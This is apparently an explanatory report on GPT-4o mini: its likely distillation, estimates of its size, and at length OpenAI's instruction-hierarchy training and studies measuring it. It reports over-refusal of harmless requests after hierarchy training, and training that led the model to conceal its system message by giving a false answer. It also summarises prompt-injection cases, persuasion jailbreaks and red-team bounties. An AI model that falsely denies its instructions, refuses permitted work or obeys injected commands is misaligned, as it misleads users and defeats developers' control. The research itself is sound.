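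Li's data are also weak evidence against GPT-4o as the teacher. At the fifth difficulty level, GPT-4o answered 2% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4o mini 48%. When GPT-4o couldn't answer, it usually said so, while GPT-4o mini usually guessed. A student model trained closely on the finished GPT-4o's replies would probably have picked up more of that caution. But OpenAI could have distilled from GPT-4o before its final training, and Li may have tested a later version than the one that existed in July 2024.

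Shared mistakes could provide better evidence. Li counts how often two models give the same wrong answer to an obscure question that both get wrong. Independently trained models almost never do, while versions built on the same parameters usually do so at least 30% of the time. Among OpenAI's model families, Li discusses GPT-5 and its successors, but not GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A high figure for that pair wouldn't be conclusive, because common training data can also lead models to share mistakes. ERNIE 4.5, from China's Baidu, matched GPT-4o and three other companies' models on 36% to 50% of such questions, which Li attributes to training on a mixture of different models' outputs.

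GPT-4o mini was probably trained on the outputs of a larger model. Distillation was already an established practice, and Google had said in May 2024 that it distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro. We can only guess whether GPT-4o mini's teacher was GPT-4o, and whether GPT-4o mini was trained to match the teacher's probabilities or only on the teacher's text.

### The figure of 8 billion parameters

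The claim that GPT-4o mini had 8 billion parameters probably began with a loose comparison. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, reported in *Mini but Mighty* that OpenAI had told the news site TechCrunch that the model was about the same size as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Of these, only Llama 3 had a published size. Google later released a smaller version of Flash called Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which suggests that the original had more than 8 billion parameters. OpenAI may have meant only that the four models competed in the same class.

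The number gained authority when it appeared in a paper by researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models find errors in clinical notes, and listed GPT-4o mini at about 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o at about 200 billion. The revision of 3 January 2025 says that these estimates, which readers could easily have taken for inside information, were "mined from public articles only" and that the researchers "cannot vouch for their accuracy". A footnote lists the articles, which are mostly blog posts about OpenAI's o1 models. The paper also gives GPT-4o mini the version number of the full GPT-4o.

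The figure was still in use almost two years later. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) states that nobody has reliably estimated the GPT-4o models' sizes. For a chart, it used the best guesses available, citing TechCrunch and a Reddit thread. The estimate in the thread's title is about 8 billion *active* parameters, those used for any one token. If the model is sparse, its total could be many times higher.

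### Estimates from speed, price and factual recall

GPT-4o mini's speed is weak evidence of its size. According to *Mini but Mighty*, it produced 108 tokens per second at launch, compared with 166 for Llama 3 8B and 63 for GPT-4o. These figures might suggest a model somewhat larger than 8 billion parameters, but speed also depends on the hardware and on how many users share it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could in theory reach 148 tokens per second on 42 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company can also spend more to serve a model faster, and the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

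Price is also a poor guide to a model's size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the API prices of large downloadable models with their known sizes and found no simple relationship, even when counting only active parameters.

Factual recall is more useful because a model has to store in its parameters any fact it can't work out. Li compared factual recall scores with parameter counts across 93 downloadable models of known size, and found that the score rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

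| Model | Li's score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.8% | 8 billion |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.4% | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3-Next | 56.4% | 80 billion, 3 billion active |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.0% | 70 billion |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | Undisclosed |

GPT-4o mini's score corresponds to about 92 billion parameters by Li's formula. The 90% range is wide, from about 29 billion to about 290 billion, a factor of 3.2 in each direction. The estimate may also be somewhat high, because Li did not deduct points for wrong answers and GPT-4o mini guessed often.

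Even so, a total of 8 billion parameters is unlikely. Li's formula would have to overestimate the model's size by a factor of more than 11, and the largest overestimate Li reports for a model of known size is sevenfold. Eight billion active parameters is still possible. Li found that recall in sparse models follows the total number of parameters more closely than the active number, and Qwen3-Next reached a similar score with only 3 billion active.

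Another method gives much lower numbers. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked for the next word. Larger models remember more of these texts. Nikolić did not test GPT-4o mini but estimated that GPT-4o has at least 111 billion parameters and that GPT-4.1 mini, which replaced GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT, has at least 12 billion. For sparse models of known size, the method's minimums ranged from 11% to 86% of the true figure. Nikolić notes that Li's method gave 137 billion for one of OpenAI's mini models, compared with the new minimum of 12 billion. The two results don't contradict each other, but they show how little anyone outside OpenAI can say about the size of these models.

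### Distillation as a product

OpenAI's customers carried out the only documented distillation of GPT-4o into GPT-4o mini. In October 2024 OpenAI introduced a distillation service in its API. A developer could store GPT-4o's answers to real requests, fine-tune GPT-4o mini on them, and use OpenAI's Evals tools to check whether the fine-tuned model had improved. The fine-tuning used the text of GPT-4o's answers, not its output probabilities.

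The service was attractive because it could save companies money. A company could collect GPT-4o's replies to its customers' emails and train GPT-4o mini to write similar ones. Even with the surcharge for fine-tuned models, GPT-4o mini then cost about an eighth as much to run as GPT-4o. The service isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained the original GPT-4o mini, since any sufficiently capable small model could have been trained this way.

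OpenAI is now closing the service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. From 2 July, it also turned away those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It set 30 November as the shutdown date for the Evals tools and recommended that customers move to another program, Promptfoo. The last day to distill GPT-4o into GPT-4o mini is 6 January 2027, which leaves about a week to use the result before both models shut down.

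## What did the instruction hierarchy teach it, and did the training work?

The instruction hierarchy is a method that ranks the sources of a language model's instructions and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presented the method three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o mini. The training seems to have made GPT-4o mini much better at keeping a developer's instructions secret. The model did not reliably obey those instructions, however, and it still often followed commands hidden in outside text.

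### The problem and the ranking

In a prompt injection, someone places text in a model's input to make it disobey the developer or user it is working for. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an email assistant to read out the latest message, which tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the sender. A model that gives all text equal authority may obey and send the user's private mail to a stranger. The researchers compare the models of the time to a computer that lets any stranger's program run with full access to private data. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers proposed doing the same for instructions.

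The system message, in which the developer sets the rules of an application, ranks highest. The user's messages come next, followed by the model's own earlier replies and then output from tools, such as search results.

A model that ignored everything below the system message would be hard to hijack but useless, so it also has to distinguish lower-level instructions that fit the higher-level ones from those that don't. If a developer has set up a car-salesman chatbot, a customer's request to speak Spanish or to suggest a family car is "aligned", and the model should comply. An instruction to become a gardening helper or to sell a car for $1 is "misaligned". So is a question about the Navier–Stokes equation, because it is unrelated to selling cars, even though it doesn't contradict the system message. The model should ignore misaligned instructions and refuse only when it has no other way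 to proceed. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a blog post named after the paper, Willison (2024) highlighted this distinction and called the paper by far OpenAI's most detailed on prompt injection.

### How OpenAI made the training data

Language models wrote much of the training data. For aligned instructions, OpenAI used a method it called context synthesis. A model wrote a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it into parts: "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". OpenAI placed these parts at different levels of the hierarchy, then trained the model to respond as if the whole request were in the system message.

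For misaligned instructions, OpenAI used the opposite method, context ignorance, which teaches the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction. OpenAI had a model write system messages containing rules, such as never giving legal advice, and user messages that tried to get around them. It then trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the user's attempt. Sometimes OpenAI instead generated answers until a second model confirmed that one followed the rule. Where no sensible answer existed, it trained the model to refuse.

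Closed tasks such as translation and summarization needed a stricter rule. A summarizer should summarize whatever text it gets, so OpenAI counted every instruction inside the text as misaligned. It produced the target answers by context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a certain prompt as it would with it. (The distillation discussed in the previous section passes on the abilities of a larger model instead.) The procedure had four steps:

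1. A model wrote injections for each task.
2. A model did the task with an extra system message, which told it to treat any instructions in the text as data.
3. GPT-4 checked the answers, and OpenAI discarded those where the injection had worked anyway.
4. OpenAI trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message.

In one example, the model must list the main verbs in a text that contains an order to output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", which includes the verb from the order.

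For web browsing, OpenAI trained a separate model to insert instructions into search results and rewarded it when they confused its target. The model under training then learned to answer as it would have without the inserted text. Here too, OpenAI treated every instruction in the results as misaligned, a simplification the researchers hoped to refine later.

The last group of examples concerned the system message itself, which may contain passwords or business rules. The model learned to refuse requests to repeat it but to answer harmless questions, such as whether it had a browser. Context ignorance had the awkward effect of teaching the model to conceal the system message by giving a false answer. When the user asks what the first message of the chat said, one target answer is that this is the first message.

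OpenAI deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. These are prompts written to make a model give answers that its safety training rules out. It also left out attempts to extract passwords and injections through tools other than the browser. If the model resisted these too, it would have learned more than the attacks it was trained on.

### The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one with the hierarchy data and one without. They also trained both on data for general capabilities, and the two scored comparably on tests of trivia and text completion. The hierarchy data increased robustness by up to 63% on the main tests, most in protecting the system message. It also increased robustness by up to 34% against kinds of attack that OpenAI had left out of the training.

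The ranking probably doesn't explain the gain of over 30% on the jailbreak tests. The researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, which the model was supposed to trust most, so following the hierarchy would not have led it to resist them. A more likely explanation is that training on many attacks made the model more resistant to anything that looked like one.

This explanation fits the results for over-refusal, which means declining or ignoring a harmless request because it resembles an attack. The trained model did worse than the other copy on two tests, one with harmless questions about the system message and one with harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The researchers had designed both tests to provoke mistakes and did not expect the model to be noticeably worse in ordinary use.

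OpenAI's researchers also tried describing the ranking in the system message. This worked much less well than training, though combining the two sometimes gave the best results. They conceded that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### Comparing GPT-4o mini with its predecessor

OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-4o mini. The launch announcement says the method helps the model resist jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract the system message, but gives no figures. Outsiders can't measure the effect directly because they have no copy of GPT-4o mini without the training.

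The nearest substitute is a comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides. The benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, and a program scores the answers. Each task has a version without conflict and one in which a lower-ranking instruction contradicts a higher-ranking one. The table gives the scores under conflict, where 100 would mean the model always did what the higher-ranking instruction required.

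| Task under conflict | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to formatting rules, one turn | 26.5 | 33.9 | 49.5 |
| Keep to formatting rules, several turns | 25.9 | 35.7 | 51.0 |
| List the verbs in a text | 34.0 | 47.7 | 77.2 |
| Translate a text into Spanish | 57.7 | 31.1 | 38.3 |
| Identify the language of a text | 2.3 | 41.1 | 99.7 |
| Deny access without the password | 43.3 | 70.3 | 91.2 |
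| Keep the password and instructions secret | 29.0 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| Process a web page that contains an instruction | 20.2 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| Find a username despite an injected question | 66.0 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Average | 33.9 | 44.3 | 70.0 |

GPT-4o mini beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on seven of the nine tasks. Its largest improvement, from 29.0 to 95.5, was in keeping secrets, where Wallace and colleagues had also found their largest gain. It still handled about 99% of ordinary password attempts correctly, so it didn't improve by refusing everything. This is the best independent evidence that the training worked.

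GPT-4o mini's worst score was zero, on a task where it had to fetch a list of usernames from a Slack channel and name the shortest, but someone had added a general-knowledge question to the list. Without the added question, it got only 59%. The score doesn't show how often it answered the question instead, but GPT-3.5 Turbo got 66% under the same attack. Wallace and colleagues had trained on injected web results and reported that the defense carried over to other tools. In GPT-4o mini it apparently did not carry over to this one, although OpenAI may have used different training data by then.

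The comparison can't isolate the effect of the hierarchy training, because GPT-4o mini was a better model in many other ways. When the instructions didn't conflict and were all in one message, it averaged 89.6, against 84.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model could also reach a similar score without this kind of training. Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B averaged 47.8 under conflict, slightly more than GPT-4o mini, and Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that any of the models from other companies had received such training.

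They also confirmed that putting a written explanation of the hierarchy before the system message did not noticeably improve GPT-4o or two other models. The models tended to follow an instruction that demanded exclusive obedience, whatever its rank.

### Contradictory formatting rules

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler conflicts. It combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least ten sentences" and "fewer than five". One rule went into the system message and the other into the user's message. The researchers tested both arrangements of each pair on every task, which made 1,200 prompts, and repeated the test with longer prompts and different layouts.

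When another rule conflicted with the system message's rule, GPT-4o mini followed the system message 45.8% of the time. This was the highest rate of the six models, ahead of GPT-4o at 40.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 29.9%. Three downloadable models scored between 9.6% and 16.4%. But GPT-4o mini could follow about 85% of the rules when given only one at a time, so the conflict reduced its compliance by nearly half. Stating in the system message that the model must always follow the rule raised compliance by less than seven percentage points.

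When GPT-4o mini followed exactly one of the two rules, it followed the developer's 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure was 23.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.4% for Qwen-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Models evidently tend strongly to follow the user's rule, which comes last and is right next to the task. If hierarchy training explains the difference, it canceled this tendency in GPT-4o mini but did not make the model prefer the developer's rule.

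Geng and colleagues did find one sign of the training. In the 2.2% of replies where GPT-4o mini pointed out the contradiction, it never followed the user's rule alone. These were a few dozen replies at most, and in more than half of them it followed neither rule.

Social status influenced the model more than the official ranking did. The researchers put both rules into the user's message and attributed them to different people or sources. GPT-4o mini preferred a chief executive's rule to an intern's 70.0% of the time, a rule from the journal *Nature* to one from a personal blog 73.2% of the time, and the view of 90% of experts to a minority view 77.8% of the time. These tests were somewhat easier because both rules were next to the task. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn such social hierarchies from the huge amount of human text they first train on, and learn the distinction between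 system and user messages only later.

### Prompt injections

GPT-4o mini did worse in tests with injected commands. *PromptShield* (2025) reports a test on 200 texts with the same harmless command hidden in each. GPT-4o mini followed the command in 58% of cases, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 43% for GPT-4o and 59% for Llama 3. With 200 texts, the 11-point gap between GPT-4o mini and its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is unlikely to be due to chance.

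The layout of the prompts may explain part of this. The hierarchy can help only if the application puts its own instructions and the outside text at different levels. Wallace and colleagues noted that developers typically pasted both into one message, and advised them to put the task in the system message instead. If the 200 prompts also combined the two, GPT-4o mini had no ranking to apply. The same would be true of many real applications.

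Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI's evidence came from too narrow a selection of attacks, and that an attacker needs only one that works. In their own evaluation, the instruction hierarchy remained vulnerable to previously published attacks, and more so to attacks adapted to the defense.

By 2026 GPT-4o mini was also well behind some newer small models at resisting attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tests agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, by hiding attacks in what the tools return. A judging model counted 33.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o mini as successful, compared with 8.4% for GPT-5 nano and an average of 19.6% for all models tested. Google's much newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse, at 41.9%, so age alone doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's result. The attacks also reduced the share of tasks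 that GPT-4o mini completed from 77.5% to 62.6%.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had warned developers soon after the launch. Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that Rehberger found the protection had little effect on common injections and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". Even the model's best score supports his warning. If the model keeps a secret from 95.5% of attacks, someone who tries 20 different attacks of average strength has about a 60% chance of getting the secret, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

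### Persuasion and refusals

Some well-known attacks on GPT-4o mini are weak evidence about the hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their benchmark because resisting them depends mainly on a model's safety training, not on how it ranks written instructions. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. All the text came from the user, and no developer's rule forbade either request, so the experiment tested OpenAI's refusal training rather than the hierarchy.

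The researchers applied seven persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority or starting with a smaller request, and paired each with a similar prompt without it. Persuasion raised the model's compliance rate from 33.3% to 72.0% over 28,000 conversations. Schneier's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* reports the increase for each of the two requests, from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs.

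The evidence is narrower than the number of conversations suggests, because the researchers used only 28 prompts (seven techniques, two requests and two versions) and ran each one 1,000 times. Repetition gives a precise compliance rate for each prompt but doesn't show how much that rate depends on the wording. For insults, compliance with the control prompts alone ranged from 2% to 90%. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings gave different results.

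In a broader follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer reasoning models with requests about six drugs or drug ingredients in 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was less than half as large as in GPT-4o mini, but the new study also left out the requests for insults, which the researchers considered easier.

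### Later versions of the method

In a standard model, only special markers between messages show where each piece of text comes from. Wallace and colleagues had suggested building the ranking into the model, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Instructional Segment Embedding*. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Wu and colleagues added a second embedding for the token's level in the ranking, so every word of a web page is labeled as outside text. This raised average accuracy under attack by up to 18.68% on their instruction-hierarchy tests.

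OpenAI kept the method and extended the ranking. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already said in 2024 that the developer should prevail over the user. OpenAI later gave developers a level of their own, below a system level for its own rules, and the order became system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express this chain of command as a formula. If C(i) is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, the set of allowed answers A(i) is

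A(i) = A(i−1) ∩ C(i), or A(i−1) if the two sets have no answer in common.

The calculation starts with all possible answers and narrows them level by level, beginning with the system level. If the developer requires English and the user wants a 20-line poem, only English poems of 20 lines remain. If the user wants the poem in French, no answer satisfies both, so only the developer's rule applies. Taken literally, the formula then also drops the request for a poem, which is cruder than what Wallace and colleagues intended.

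Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini by reinforcement learning on tasks simple enough for a short Python program to grade, such as never revealing a PIN. They avoided using a model as the judge because it can make mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit. Throughout training, an attacking model tested and revised its messages against the latest version of GPT-5 mini. To prevent over-refusal, some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as failure. A version trained without those tasks was slightly more robust but scored 61% instead of 77% for helpfulness on safety tests.

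Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test rose from 44% to 100%. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the side effects under the heading "No capability regressions", but they include a fall from 71% to 66% in how often the model's chat answers beat o1's, and a fall in user preference from 46% to 40%. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight.

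The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded at a given task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers broke the original GPT-5 mini in 36.2% of their assignments and the retrained model in 11.7%, although they made more attempts on the retrained model. When a second copy of the model checked the answers, the figure fell to 7.1%. OpenAI also combines hierarchy training with automated monitors in its products, and describes resistance to such attacks as "a hard, open problem".
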